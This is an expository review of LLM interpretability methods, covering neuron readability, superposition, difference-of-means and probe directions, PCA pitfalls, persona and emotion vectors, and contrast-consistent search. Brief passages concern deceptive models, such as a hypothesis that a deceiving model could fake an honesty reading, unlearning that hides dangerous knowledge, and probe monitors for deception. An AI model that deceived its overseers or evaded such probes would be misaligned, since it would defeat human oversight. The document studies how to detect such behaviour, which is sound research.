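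Their third result is that they usually had to change many neurons before the model got a fact wrong, which fits the older view that no single neuron stores a fact. But the neurons involved generally represented concepts related to that fact. Facts reached the output by several paths, each of them readable.

### How many neurons each token needs

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied a similar test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons on every token, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study measured how many neurons each model had to keep to hold the rise in loss at 2.9%.

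In all four families of dense models, the share fell as the models grew. It went from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3, a family from Google. But the total number of neurons grew much faster than the share fell, so the number that each token needed went up:

| Family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
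| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The study didn't try to label any neurons, so it doesn't show that they are unreadable, but its results show that a researcher could have a lot to read even if they are readable. Cammarata estimates that 2–4% of the poles in Qwen3-32B are beyond understanding. If the same were true of the neurons that the largest Gemma model needs, each token would involve 5,700 to 11,400 neurons that no one could understand, and a full account of one sentence would have to cover many tokens.

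inneratom-ai also found that the model in Goodfire's experiments looks less sparse when one counts differently. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8%, but they left untouched a shared expert that runs on every token. With that expert included, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons. Ranking all the neurons together was more efficient, but the model still needed 12% of them to stay within the same rise in loss.

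The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends an expert mainly legal text, the strongest activations of that expert's neurons will come from legal text, whatever the neurons compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai replaced the router's groups with groups from a standard clustering algorithm, and the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent selectivity in those models came from the sorting. This may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is, and inneratom-ai has not yet run the check on that model.

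Other critics doubted that the essay changes much. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford University considers it hardly more than a hunch that leaves the underlying problems just as hard. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings, and objected that the essay would give the public unrealistic ideas about the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture.

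Potts's remark seems less fair after November, since two groups have now published experiments, but Hilton's objection still stands. A person could know the main job of 90% of the neurons in a model and still be unable to say how those neurons together write a program or decide to refuse a request. Safety arguments usually need that second kind of understanding. Cammarata has said that some readers took his claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

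### Neurons that recur across models

Some neurons may be much more readable than others, which would let both sides find plenty of good examples. In June 2026, before the essay, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues reported such a pattern in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They ran about 10 million tokens through pairs of separately trained language models and measured how strongly each neuron in one correlated with each neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as "Rosetta Neurons" if each was the other's best match. They did the same with images in vision models.

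Larger models had more Rosetta Neurons, but these made up a smaller share of all neurons. Their number grew roughly as the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a model with 2 million neurons would have about 10 times as many Rosetta Neurons as a model with 40,000, but their share would be about a fifth as large. Untrained models produced few matches and no such trend, so having more neurons to choose from does not fully explain the growth.

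The Rosetta Neurons also became more selective as models grew, while a growing number of other neurons remained less selective. Dravid and colleagues suggest this happens because features compete for a limited number of neurons. In their account, the most important features get neurons largely to themselves, and the rest remain in superposition, mixed together in ways that differ from model to model.

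This is hard to reconcile with the claim that nearly all neurons are clean, but it does not refute it. A neuron can be readable without recurring in another model, because two models might divide the same subject in different but equally sensible ways. A readable neuron for a broad category would also look unselective. The explanation assumes superposition, so its good fit to the growth curve is weak evidence for superposition.

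### Is the compression in the residual stream?

Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, proposed how a model could have both superposition and readable neurons. She expects models to compress features into nearly perpendicular directions in the residual stream, but not in the hidden vector of the MLP block. The claim covers well-trained models that are close to full capacity, since a model with spare capacity would not need to compress features.

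She gives four reasons. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and correcting the errors probably wouldn't be worth it. The stream needs compression much more than the MLP blocks do. A method called VPD, which splits a model's weights into subcomponents, found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons, whereas one might expect it to find more if the blocks held more features than neurons.

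The numbers for Gemma 3 support her point about the stream. The largest model has 1.33 million neurons, which all add their outputs to a stream with only 5,376 coordinates. Even the 286,000 neurons that matter for one token outnumber those coordinates 53 to one. Their output vectors cannot all be perpendicular, so the stream has to hold overlapping contributions unless most of the neurons add much the same thing. The hidden vector in each layer has 21,504 coordinates, four times as many as the stream, and only one block uses it.

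Linsefors acknowledges the obvious difficulty that language models seem to store more facts than they have neurons. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbian Memories*, show how large the gap could be. They found a formula for the weights of an MLP block that stores a given set of facts without any training. Storing F facts takes a number of parameters proportional to F × log F, the best rate that information theory allows. Earlier experiments suggest that trained language models come close to this rate.

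If the constant of proportionality is 1 and the logarithm has base 2, a million facts take about 20 million parameters. In a block that reads and writes vectors with 4,096 coordinates, each neuron has 4,096 input weights and 4,096 output weights. About 2,400 neurons are therefore enough, or roughly 400 facts per neuron.

Whether this means that the neurons are in superposition depends on what counts as a feature. If every fact is a feature, there are far more features than neurons. But a fact could be a combination of simpler features that each have their own neuron. With three neurons per fact, 20 neurons allow 1,140 combinations. Shone and Dunlap's results favour this second explanation, since the neurons behind a fact generally represented related concepts. Garcia and colleagues' formula describes what an MLP block can do, but it doesn't establish which arrangement a trained model uses.

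Some evidence counts against Linsefors. The "social security" neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found were polysemantic and identified the phrase only in combination. Tigges and colleagues still found some polysemantic neurons in a much newer model. Linsefors is probably right that the stream is far more compressed than the hidden vector, but the results seem to fit "much less in the MLP neurons" better than "not in the MLP neurons".

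### What is left of whole-layer reading

If most neurons are readable, one of the original reasons for reading whole layers is much weaker. Researchers can no longer assume that they need a second model to make sense of a neuron. But this argument applies to the hidden vector of the MLP block, and most of the methods in the rest of this account read the residual stream, which has no neurons. To find out whether the stream represents a singular subject or a false statement, a researcher still has to read its coordinates together.

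People at Goodfire seem to agree. According to Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, the company's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, considers MLP blocks fairly sparse and already tractable, but expects the residual stream to need a learned decomposition and attention to need another method. Goodfire's *the world inside neural networks* also describes joint patterns that no single unit could display, such as the days of the week arranged in a loop.

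Readable neurons can also be used to steer a model. Each neuron has a fixed output vector, which a researcher can add to the residual stream during a run like any other steering vector. Shone and Dunlap, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), found that these vectors steered models about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in finetuned models, and helped show that most of the "unlearning" methods the researchers tested appear to hide dangerous knowledge instead of removing it.

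Neurons did less well at detection. They generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually not as well as classifiers trained on labelled examples. Harmful text ranges from threats to instructions for making weapons, so there is little reason to expect one neuron to track all of it. But neurons need no labels, so they are useful when nobody has yet collected examples of the behaviour.

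## How does comparing contrasting inputs isolate a meaning?

In most methods for reading the residual stream, the researcher starts with a concept, writes inputs that differ in that concept and in as little else as possible, and then looks for the direction that separates the resulting vectors. Researchers who study neurons instead find a neuron first and name it afterwards.

A contrast pair is two inputs that are alike except in the concept under study. For grammatical number, one such pair is "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like", which share a topic, a verb and a last word. Subtracting the second sentence's activation vector at "like" from the first's removes whatever the two vectors have in common, and most of what remains should reflect the difference between singular and plural.

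### The method on four vectors

A single pair is not enough, because "athlete" and "athletes" also differ in length and in how often people use them. Researchers therefore write many pairs and average. Here is a toy version with two pairs and three coordinates:

| Pair | Positive input | Negative input | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | (2, 0, −1) |
| 2 | (3, 4, 1) | (1, 4, 2) | (2, 0, −1) |

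The second coordinate might track the topic. It varies more than the others, but it is the same within each pair, so it is zero in the differences.

The positive vectors average (2.5, 2.5, 0.5) and the negative ones (0.5, 2.5, 1.5). Subtracting gives the difference of means, v = (2, 0, −1). To score a vector, we take its dot product with v. The positive inputs score 4 and 5, and the negative ones −1 and 0. The point midway between the two means, (1.5, 2.5, 1), scores 2, which serves as the cutoff. A new vector, (2, 3, 0), scores 2 × 2 + 0 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 4, so it counts as positive. (Dividing v by its length, √5, would not change the verdict.)

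Averaging the two differences in the table gives the same v as subtracting the two averages. This is always true when every positive input has a negative partner, so pairing helps only through the choice of inputs. If the second negative input were missing, the negative average would be (0, 1, 1) and the difference of means would be (2.5, 1.5, −0.5). The direction would then partly reflect topic, and a text on the right topic would score higher whatever its grammar.

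*Retrieval is Enough* (2026) describes the method as a short recipe for an AI agent. The agent writes 25 pairs of sentences that differ only in the word that carries the concept, records the vector at that word, and subtracts the mean vector for one side of the pairs from the mean for the other. It then takes the dot product of this difference and the vector it wants to read. The sign of the score shows which side of the concept the vector is on, and its size shows how strongly.

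### Where to take the reading

A model with 32 layers produces 32 residual-stream vectors at each token position, so the researcher has to choose a layer and a position. Many use the last token, because attention can gather information from the whole text there. Another option is the token that names the concept, such as "happiness" in a prompt that asks about the happiness of a scenario.

Zou and colleagues compared readings at the last token and at the word "happiness" in the smallest LLaMA-2-Chat model, using a test of how pleasant various scenarios are. Accuracy was 79.2% at the last token and 76.5% at "happiness". When they added a remark in which the user suggested a random answer, accuracy fell to 67.8% at the last token but only to 74.6% at "happiness". The last token is where the model produces its answer, which may make it more sensitive to the user's hint.

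If the concept is a quality of a longer text, such as its tone, researchers usually average activations over many tokens. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes an average over the prompt, an average over the response, and the vector at the last prompt token. Its experiments use the response average from a layer about halfway through the model, where earlier work had found directions most effective for changing behaviour.

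The choice of layer matters because the direction changes with depth. In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) computed differences of means for 17 concepts in 29 models and tracked each concept through the layers around a peak in the separation between the two groups. The directions at the start and end of this range had an average cosine of only 0.285, while noise in the estimates alone would have left it at about 0.97. A direction from one layer may therefore work badly at another.

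This can be true even though Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Suppose an early block adds (1, 0) for singular subjects and a later block adds (0, 3). The difference of means is (1, 0) after the first block and (1, 3) after the second, and the cosine between them is 1/√10, or about 0.32. The direction has changed a lot, but the first block's contribution is still there and still means the same thing.

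Researchers also have to decide which inputs count as positive. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) sorts arguments by whether the model labels them valid, not by whether they are valid, because it studies the model's judgement. The two ways of sorting give different directions if the model mislabels many arguments.

A concept with no obvious opposite can be contrasted with an average over many other words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) gets a vector for "Jupiter" by recording the activations at that word and subtracting the average over 100 other words, from "gondola" to "knowledge". The subtraction is needed because all words share a large common component. If two words have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical. Subtracting the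 shared (10, 0) leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions.

### Difference of means or a linear probe?

The difference of means uses only the two averages and ignores how the vectors spread around them. A linear probe uses every example. The most common kind, logistic regression, gives each vector x a probability of being positive,

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b)),

and training adjusts the weights w and the offset b until the probabilities match the labels as well as possible. On the four vectors above, with no limit on the size of the weights, w approaches the direction of (7, −1, −4).

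| Vector | Score on (2, 0, −1) | Score on (7, −1, −4) |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0), positive | 4 | 13 |
| (3, 4, 1), positive | 5 | 13 |
| (0, 1, 1), negative | −1 | −5 |
| (1, 4, 2), negative | 0 | −5 |

The probe separates the groups by a wider gap than the difference of means does. The distance between the lowest score in the positive group and the highest in the negative group, divided by the length of the direction, is 2.22 for the probe and 1.79 for the difference of means. The probe widens the gap by giving the second coordinate a weight of −1, even though that coordinate has the same average in both groups. Scores on the difference of means rise by 1 when the topic changes from the first pair to the second, and this weight cancels that rise.

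*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) calls a probe a filter and a difference of means a pattern. The filter gives the easiest readout of a concept, so it is better for detection. The pattern shows how activations change when the concept changes, which the probe's weights do not, so it is needed to find what the concept adds to the residual stream.

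Henry compared logistic regression with the simpler difference of means on 17 concepts in each of six models, training each method on 400 examples and testing it on 100 new ones. Logistic regression had an average AUROC of 0.998, and the difference of means averaged 0.965. AUROC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

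Most of that gap came from the 22 of 102 combinations of model and concept where the difference of means scored below 0.95. The probe added 0.119 in those cases, but only 0.002 in the 54 where the difference of means had already reached 0.99. The weak cases were mainly deception, threat severity, causation and authorisation. For the last three, the probe did as well as usual, so the information was present but the difference of means didn't capture it. This matters for safety because a monitor would need to read some of these concepts.

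The general reason, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), is that the line between two averages is not always the one that best separates the groups. But with more coordinates than examples, a probe can fit almost any labels, so its accuracy on the training examples means little. Henry put both members of each contrast pair in the training set or both in the test set. Otherwise the probe could have done well on a test sentence because it had trained on a nearly identical one.

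### Principal component analysis and the centring trap

Principal component analysis, or PCA, finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. Researchers can apply it to the differences between the activations for each pair of contrasting inputs, in the hope that the contrast is the largest source of variation. The standard version first centres the vectors by subtracting their average from each one.

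In the toy example, both differences are (2, 0, −1), so their average is also (2, 0, −1). Centring subtracts that average from each difference, which leaves (0, 0, 0) both times. This removes the contrast, because it is exactly what the two differences share, and PCA has no variation left to analyse.

In real data the differences vary a little, which makes the failure harder to notice. If they are (2, 1, −1) and (2, −1, −1), centring subtracts their mean, (2, 0, −1), and leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0). PCA then returns (0, 1, 0), a direction that tracks the topic and is perpendicular to the contrast.

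Mixing the order within pairs fixes this. If the second pair runs from negative to positive, the differences before centring are (2, 0, −1) and (−2, 0, 1). Their average is zero, so centring changes nothing and PCA recovers the line through (2, 0, −1). PCA doesn't determine which end of the line is positive, so the researcher needs a few labelled examples to set the sign. Centring still leaves all the differences on the right line when three pairs are in one order and one is in the other, so the mix doesn't have to be even.

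The method in Appendix C.1 of the paper by Zou and colleagues pairs texts at random. When the two texts in a pair differ in the concept, either one may come first, so the differences point both ways and centring, which subtracts their mean, does not remove the contrast. The method then normalises the differences, runs PCA and uses labels to set the sign. The appendix does not mention centring or explain why the random order matters. The main text includes an explicit safeguard, a factor of (−1)ⁱ that flips every second difference, but only in the formula for functions such as lying. A reader who replaced the random pairs with pairs that always put the positive text first, and used standard PCA software, which centres the data, could lose the contrast.

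*On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (2026) describes the PCA recipe with centring, followed by a majority rule over labelled examples to set the sign. If all the pairs are ordered the same way, the sign rule can't repair the damage done by centring, because it only chooses between the two directions along the line PCA has found.

PCA without centring also works if the contrast is strong enough. Henry shows that it finds the main axis of Σ + μμᵀ, where μ is the average difference and Σ describes how the differences vary around it. Centring removes μμᵀ, the term that contains the contrast. But if Σ is large, PCA can still miss the contrast. If the differences are (2, 3, −1) and (2, −3, −1), the variation along the topic is 3² = 9 and the contrast contributes 2² + 1² = 5, so PCA returns the topic, while the difference of means is still (2, 0, −1).

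Henry's measurements fit this account. At the layer where Henry took most readings, the difference of means beat uncentred PCA by only 0.007 AUROC on average, but by 0.139 in the 26 of 204 comparisons where the two directions had a cosine below 0.9. PCA seems to have little advantage for matched pairs and a two-sided concept. PCA is more useful when pairs don't match or when a concept needs more than one direction.

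### Linear artificial tomography

PCA became popular through linear artificial tomography, a method that Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023. *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues, 2025) calls this method foundational. The method's name is an analogy to brain scanning, in which researchers present a stimulus, record the activity and fit a model to the recordings.

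Zou and colleagues wrapped each text in a template because they found that a striking text does not always produce a strong response inside the model. For truthfulness, for example, the template asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in an answer, gives a question and an answer, and ends with "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". The researchers record the vector at the last token, where the model is about to complete the sentence.

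They used a different template for processes such as lying or following instructions, which they call functions. To study honesty, they told a chat model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, then supplied a statement as its response. They repeated this with the same statement but changed the instruction to "a dishonest person". Because a function should be active throughout a response, they recorded a vector at every token. A 20-token statement therefore gives 20 pairs of vectors, and the two vectors in each pair come from the same point in the same statement but follow different instructions.

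Between 5 and 128 pairs were typically enough. The procedure finds the line without labels, which helps with concepts that people cannot label reliably. It does use labelled examples to set the sign and choose the layer.

Zou and colleagues also proposed four kinds of evidence that a direction represents the concept it seems to represent. For correlation, researchers check whether the scores predict the concept, including on unfamiliar data. For manipulation, they strengthen or weaken the pattern and check whether behaviour changes. For termination, they remove the pattern to see whether performance drops, and for recovery, they put it back to see whether performance returns. Only correlation tests reading alone, while the other three address whether the model uses what the reading shows.

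Their TruthfulQA results include both kinds of test. The gain of 18.1 percentage points over the ordinary zero-shot score, mentioned earlier, came from changing the model's activations to make its answers more honest. In a separate reading test, they left the model alone and used its score on a truthfulness direction to pick among the answer choices. They built the direction from three different small sets of examples, which gives the ranges in the last column:

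| LLaMA-2-Chat model | Most likely answer | Asking the model to rate truthfulness | Reading the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 31.0% | 32.2% | 55.0–58.9% |
| 13B | 35.9% | 50.3% | 49.6–54.2% |
| 70B | 29.9% | 59.2% | 65.9–69.8% |
| Average | 32.3% | 47.2% | 56.8–60.7% |

The best average, 60.7%, is 28.4 points above the standard method, which picks the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. But asking the model how truthful each answer is, without looking inside it, gains 14.9 of those points. For the 13B model, reading the direction was barely better than asking.

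Zou and colleagues concluded that the models often know the right answer but fail to give it, which they describe as dishonesty. The gap shows that the vectors contain information the standard score misses, but the test does not establish dishonesty. TruthfulQA asks about common misconceptions, and a model trained to predict text may assign a misconception high probability just because people often repeat it.

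### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues adapted the difference of means to character traits, such as sycophancy, and called the results persona vectors. This version compares the model's own responses. The researcher writes one instruction that encourages the trait and one that discourages it, and asks the model the same questions under both. To get the two means, the researcher averages the residual stream over the tokens of each response, then over all responses of each kind.

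Much of this process can be automated. In *PERSONA* (2026), a language model turns a trait description into the instructions, the questions and a scoring guide. *Persona Matters* uses 20 questions and five versions of each instruction, so the vector depends less on the wording of any one prompt.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applied the method to 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. The traits ranged from empathy in a clinician to resourcefulness in an agent, with 40 questions for each. In Qwen3-8B, 24 traits were strong without intervention. Another 28 were weaker but increased when the researchers added the vector during a run, which is some evidence that those vectors captured the traits.

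The method failed for "evil" in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write evil responses, which left no positive examples to average. Zeng and colleagues instead extracted a vector from a fine-tuned version of the model and transferred it to the original. The vector still produced the trait there, though some refusals remained in the model's reasoning. The quality of a contrast depends on the examples on both sides, and safety training can stop a model from writing one side's examples for the traits that safety researchers want to study.

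A model may also ignore an instruction or follow it only partly. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, using five instructions and 240 questions per role. They had another model judge all 1,200 responses for each role and kept only those in which the responding model took on the role at least partly.

Lu and colleagues compared two ways to find an axis that measures how far a model is from its usual assistant character. They ran PCA on the centred role vectors, and they also subtracted the average of the roles from the average of the default responses. At the middle layer of each model, the two axes had a cosine similarity above 0.71. Centring did no harm here because PCA was used to find how the roles differ, not what they share. They still recommend the difference of means for other models, because the largest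 variation among roles isn't guaranteed to run towards the assistant.

Researchers can also repeat the extraction at different stages of training. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) did this for four traits in two open models, OLMo-3-7B and Apertus-8B, and found the vectors informative across checkpoints. The paper treats a persona vector as a summary of a representation, not a full account of the mechanism behind the trait.

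### Emotion vectors from synthetic stories

Hand-written pairs limited early studies to a few concepts at a time. Sofroniew and colleagues largely removed this limit in 2026 by having Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions, which they used to study the same model. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) describes the design and repeats it on Google's Gemma 2 27B. The story-writing model produced 12 stories about each emotion for each of 100 topics, without naming the emotion, for a total of 205,200 stories.

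For each story, the method averages the residual stream from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be clear. It then averages over all the stories for one emotion and subtracts the average over all 171 emotions. Every emotion appears with every topic equally often, so the topics should largely cancel, even though no two stories differ only in emotion.

The researchers then remove variation unrelated to emotion. They run neutral dialogues through the model, use PCA to find the directions that account for half of the variance in the activations, and subtract each emotion vector's component along those directions. For example, suppose the raw emotion vector is (2, 1, −1) and neutral text varies mainly along (0, 1, 0). The vector's component along that direction is 1, and removing it leaves (2, 0, −1). In Gemma, this step removed 18% of the variance in the emotion vectors.

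The method isn't given any information about which emotions are alike, so whether similar emotions get similar vectors is a useful check. In Gemma, the vector for "afraid" had a cosine similarity of 0.987 with "scared", and "joyful" had 0.977 with "happy". The main axis of variation ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It correlated at 0.72 with people's pleasantness ratings for 45 of the emotions, while Hollowell reports 0.81 for the original study. A second axis correlated at 0.67 with arousal ratings, close to the original 0.66. But that match depended on using all 171 emotions and a late layer, so Hollowell does not count it as replicated.

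Some of this structure is already present in Gemma's embedding table, before any deep processing. The table alone produced a correlation of 0.48 with pleasantness but only 0.18 with arousal, so the later layers seem to build most of the arousal axis.

Hollowell also looked at where each vector scored highest in ordinary text. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens with no conceptual content. When a document contained the emotion word, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time. The highest-scoring token is therefore a poor guide to what a vector represents, for much the same reason that a neuron's top examples can mislead. Whole passages are more informative, and the emotional parts of a text tended to score higher than the text around them.

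A vector computed from stories might also reflect the habits of the model that wrote them. To separate the effect of the reader from that of the writer, *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) had Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B each read both its own stories and the other's. The design was smaller, with each model writing nine stories per emotion, or 1,539 stories in all.

### A thousand pairs of opposites

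*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov et al., October 2026) returned to explicit pairs on a much larger scale. It covered 1,036 concepts relevant to AI safety, each with a named opposite, such as real goal pursuit and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in how a task is scored). For each pair, a person supplied only a short description of the contrast. Two models then wrote stories in five languages and ten genres, with ten setups for each combination. Each setup led to two stories, one for each side, with the same characters and similar events. This produced 1,000 stories for each side of a pair, about 2 million in all, for roughly $500.

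The main change from the emotion vectors is the use of a named opposite. Scherbakov and colleagues argue that subtracting the average of all emotions gives a vector whose meaning depends on which emotions are in the list. Suppose the first coordinate is pleasantness and the second is arousal, with calm at (1, −1), anxious at (−1, 1) and sad at (−1, −1). Calm minus the average of the three is (4/3, −2/3), whose pleasantness component is twice as large as its arousal component. Adding joyful at (1, 1) to the list changes this vector to (1, −1). Calm minus anxious is (2, −2) with or without joyful, so its direction does not depend on the other emotions in the list.

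They extracted vectors from base and chat versions of three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, again averaging over the tokens after the first 50. With eight stories per side, the median AUROC on new stories ranged from 0.81 to 0.93 across models, but two vectors made from separate sets of eight stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the AUROC rose to at least 0.985 and the cosine similarity to between 0.91 and 0.93.

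A vector can therefore classify stories accurately even when its direction is still imprecise. If the errors in each average are independent, the cosine between two vectors built from N stories each should be about N/(N + k), where k measures how noisy one story is relative to the contrast. Setting k = 10.5 gives 0.43 for 8 stories and 0.92 for 128, which matches the measurements. Each eight-story vector would then have a cosine of √0.43 ≈ 0.66 with the true direction. This is enough to sort most stories correctly, but treating such a vector as the model's representation of the concept would be risky.

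The same formula predicts a cosine of 0.98 for 500 stories, but the researchers measured 0.994 to 0.995. The 500-story samples kept each story with its partner, while the smaller samples drew the two sides independently. Pairing the stories seems to have removed about three quarters of the disagreement the formula predicts, as expected if pairing cancels out the topic.

Some directions needed more stories than others to settle. The slowest 5% of pairs included truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and egoism versus altruism. Pairs whose two sides used similar words tended to settle more slowly. This suggests that vocabulary helps define the directions that settle with fewer stories, and a difference in vocabulary is not always a difference in the concept.

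The vectors also worked on kinds of story the researchers had left out. When they built each vector without one language, genre or story-writing model and tested it on the missing group, the median AUROC was at least 0.993. The vectors' directions changed most with the model that wrote the stories. A vector built from one model's stories had a median cosine similarity of about 0.87 with a vector built from the other model's, compared with about 0.95 when only the language changed.

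To test the vectors on ordinary text, they scored 128,000 chat exchanges and 128,000 web passages. Another model judged whether the highest-scoring texts expressed the concept. All 1,036 pairs had at least one confirmed example in every model family, which is a low standard, but about 90% had at least 64. This is good evidence that high-scoring texts often express the labeled concept. It doesn't show how many examples the vectors missed, because the judge saw only high-scoring texts.

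Scherbakov and colleagues also tracked the scores while chat models worked on impossible coding tasks. As the failures accumulated, the scores moved towards fear in all three models. They warn that a high score can come from a nearby or correlated direction, so the model might be representing the growing number of error messages in its context rather than fear. In Gemma, for example, the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a cosine of 0.987, so a high score on one almost always means a high score on the other.

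## When does a contrast pick up the wrong thing?

A direction can separate two groups of texts perfectly without measuring the concept the researcher had in mind. Sometimes there are too few examples for the number of coordinates, so some direction will fit any labels. In other cases the groups differ in something besides the concept, such as length. More examples of the same kind help only with the first problem.

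### More dimensions than examples

Suppose a researcher records 100 activation vectors from a layer with 2,304 coordinates and labels each one +1 or −1. To fit the labels exactly, a linear probe needs a list of 2,304 weights, w, that satisfies one equation per example:

w · xᵢ = yᵢ, for i = 1 to 100.

If the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for any labels. The solutions form a family with 2,304 − 100 = 2,204 dimensions, because adding any vector perpendicular to all 100 examples to a solution leaves the examples' scores unchanged.

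The same thing happens with two examples in three dimensions. Let (1, 0, 2) have the label +1 and (0, 1, 1) the label −1. The weights (1, −1, 0) and (−1, −2, 1) both fit these labels, but they give a new vector, (2, 1, 0), scores of 1 and −4 respectively. If we swap the labels, the weights (−1, 1, 0) fit them. Perfect accuracy on the examples used to find a direction therefore doesn't show that the direction captures what the labels stand for, since weights can fit random labels just as well.

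The difference of means has the same problem, even though it has no weights to adjust. Suppose 100 random vectors of length 1, each with 2,304 dimensions, are split at random into two groups of 50. Each vector is included in its own group's average, which moves its score 1/50 towards the correct side. Its chance overlaps with the other 99 vectors typically move the score only a fifth as much, since √99/√2,304 ≈ 0.21, so almost every vector lands on the correct side even though the split is meaningless. Real activation vectors resemble each other more than random ones do, which weakens the effect but doesn't remove it.

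The remedy is to test the direction on examples that weren't used to find it. In *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026), researchers tried to predict whether a model's answer would derail, using the vector just before the answer began. They had 100 examples, 42 of which derailed, and each vector had 8,192 coordinates. They measured accuracy only on held-out examples and penalised large weights. They also repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels, to measure the accuracy it would reach by chance.

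### Differences that accompany the concept

Held-out examples won't reveal a flaw they share with the examples used for fitting. Suppose the first coordinate tracks a concept and the second tracks length, and every positive text is long. The positive texts are at (1, 2) and the negative ones at (0, 0), so the difference of means is (1, 2). Along this direction, the two groups score 5 and 0, and a cutoff of 2.5 classifies every new text of these two kinds correctly. But a long text without the concept, at (0, 2), scores 4 and counts as positive, while a short text with the concept, at (1, 0), scores 1 and counts as negative.

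The two sides of a contrast often differ in wording and length by accident. One pair in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* has two programs meant to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list, but the incorrect one looks at odd positions. It also uses a loop where the correct one has a single line, and the two programs use different variable names and different tests for oddness. Any of these differences could end up in the direction.

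When the negative texts are a random sample, a contrast often picks up the broader topic. For example, comparing texts that mention JSON, a format for storing data, with ordinary web text may give a direction for programming rather than for mentions of JSON.

A difference in a single token can matter just as much. If one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", the vectors at the last token will differ strongly because the words differ, whatever the question was.

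Most current methods cannot separate concepts that usually occur together, according to Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025) in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*. In one case they cite, steering a model towards happiness made it refuse fewer harmful requests, possibly because cheerful text and compliant text tend to go together.

Finally, the researcher may have specified the wrong concept. Telling a model to be honest or dishonest should activate its representation of its own honesty. Wehner and colleagues hypothesize, without testing it, that in a model that was trying to deceive, the same instruction might instead activate something like "the human wants me to be honest". This could happen even if the paired prompts differed by only one word. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds that probing can only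 find concepts that people have already defined well enough to build a dataset for.

### Contrast-consistent search

Truth is especially hard to specify, because people can label what they believe is true but not what the model represents as true. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find a direction for truth without labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, uses the rule that a statement and its negation cannot both be true.

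The method takes yes-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and answers each one both ways. It records the vector at the last token of each version, then subtracts the average "Yes" vector from every "Yes" vector and the average "No" vector from every "No" vector. The same kind of centring can ruin PCA on matched pairs, but here it is useful because it removes the difference between the words "Yes" and "No", which all the pairs share. The difference between true and false remains, because "Yes" is the true answer to some questions and the false answer to others.

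A probe then turns each vector into a probability that the statement is true, p₊ for the "Yes" version and p₋ for the "No" version. Training adjusts the probe to make this loss as small as possible, on average:

(p₊ − (1 − p₋))² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is small when at least one probability is close to zero, which stops the probe from outputting 0.5 for every input. With p₊ = 0.9 and p₋ = 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. With both at 0.5, it is 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

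Across ten datasets, the probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer, and 83.7% for logistic regression trained with labels. When Burns and colleagues put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt, the accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the probe's accuracy went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They argued that the method finds truth because few other features in a model would satisfy the same consistency rule.

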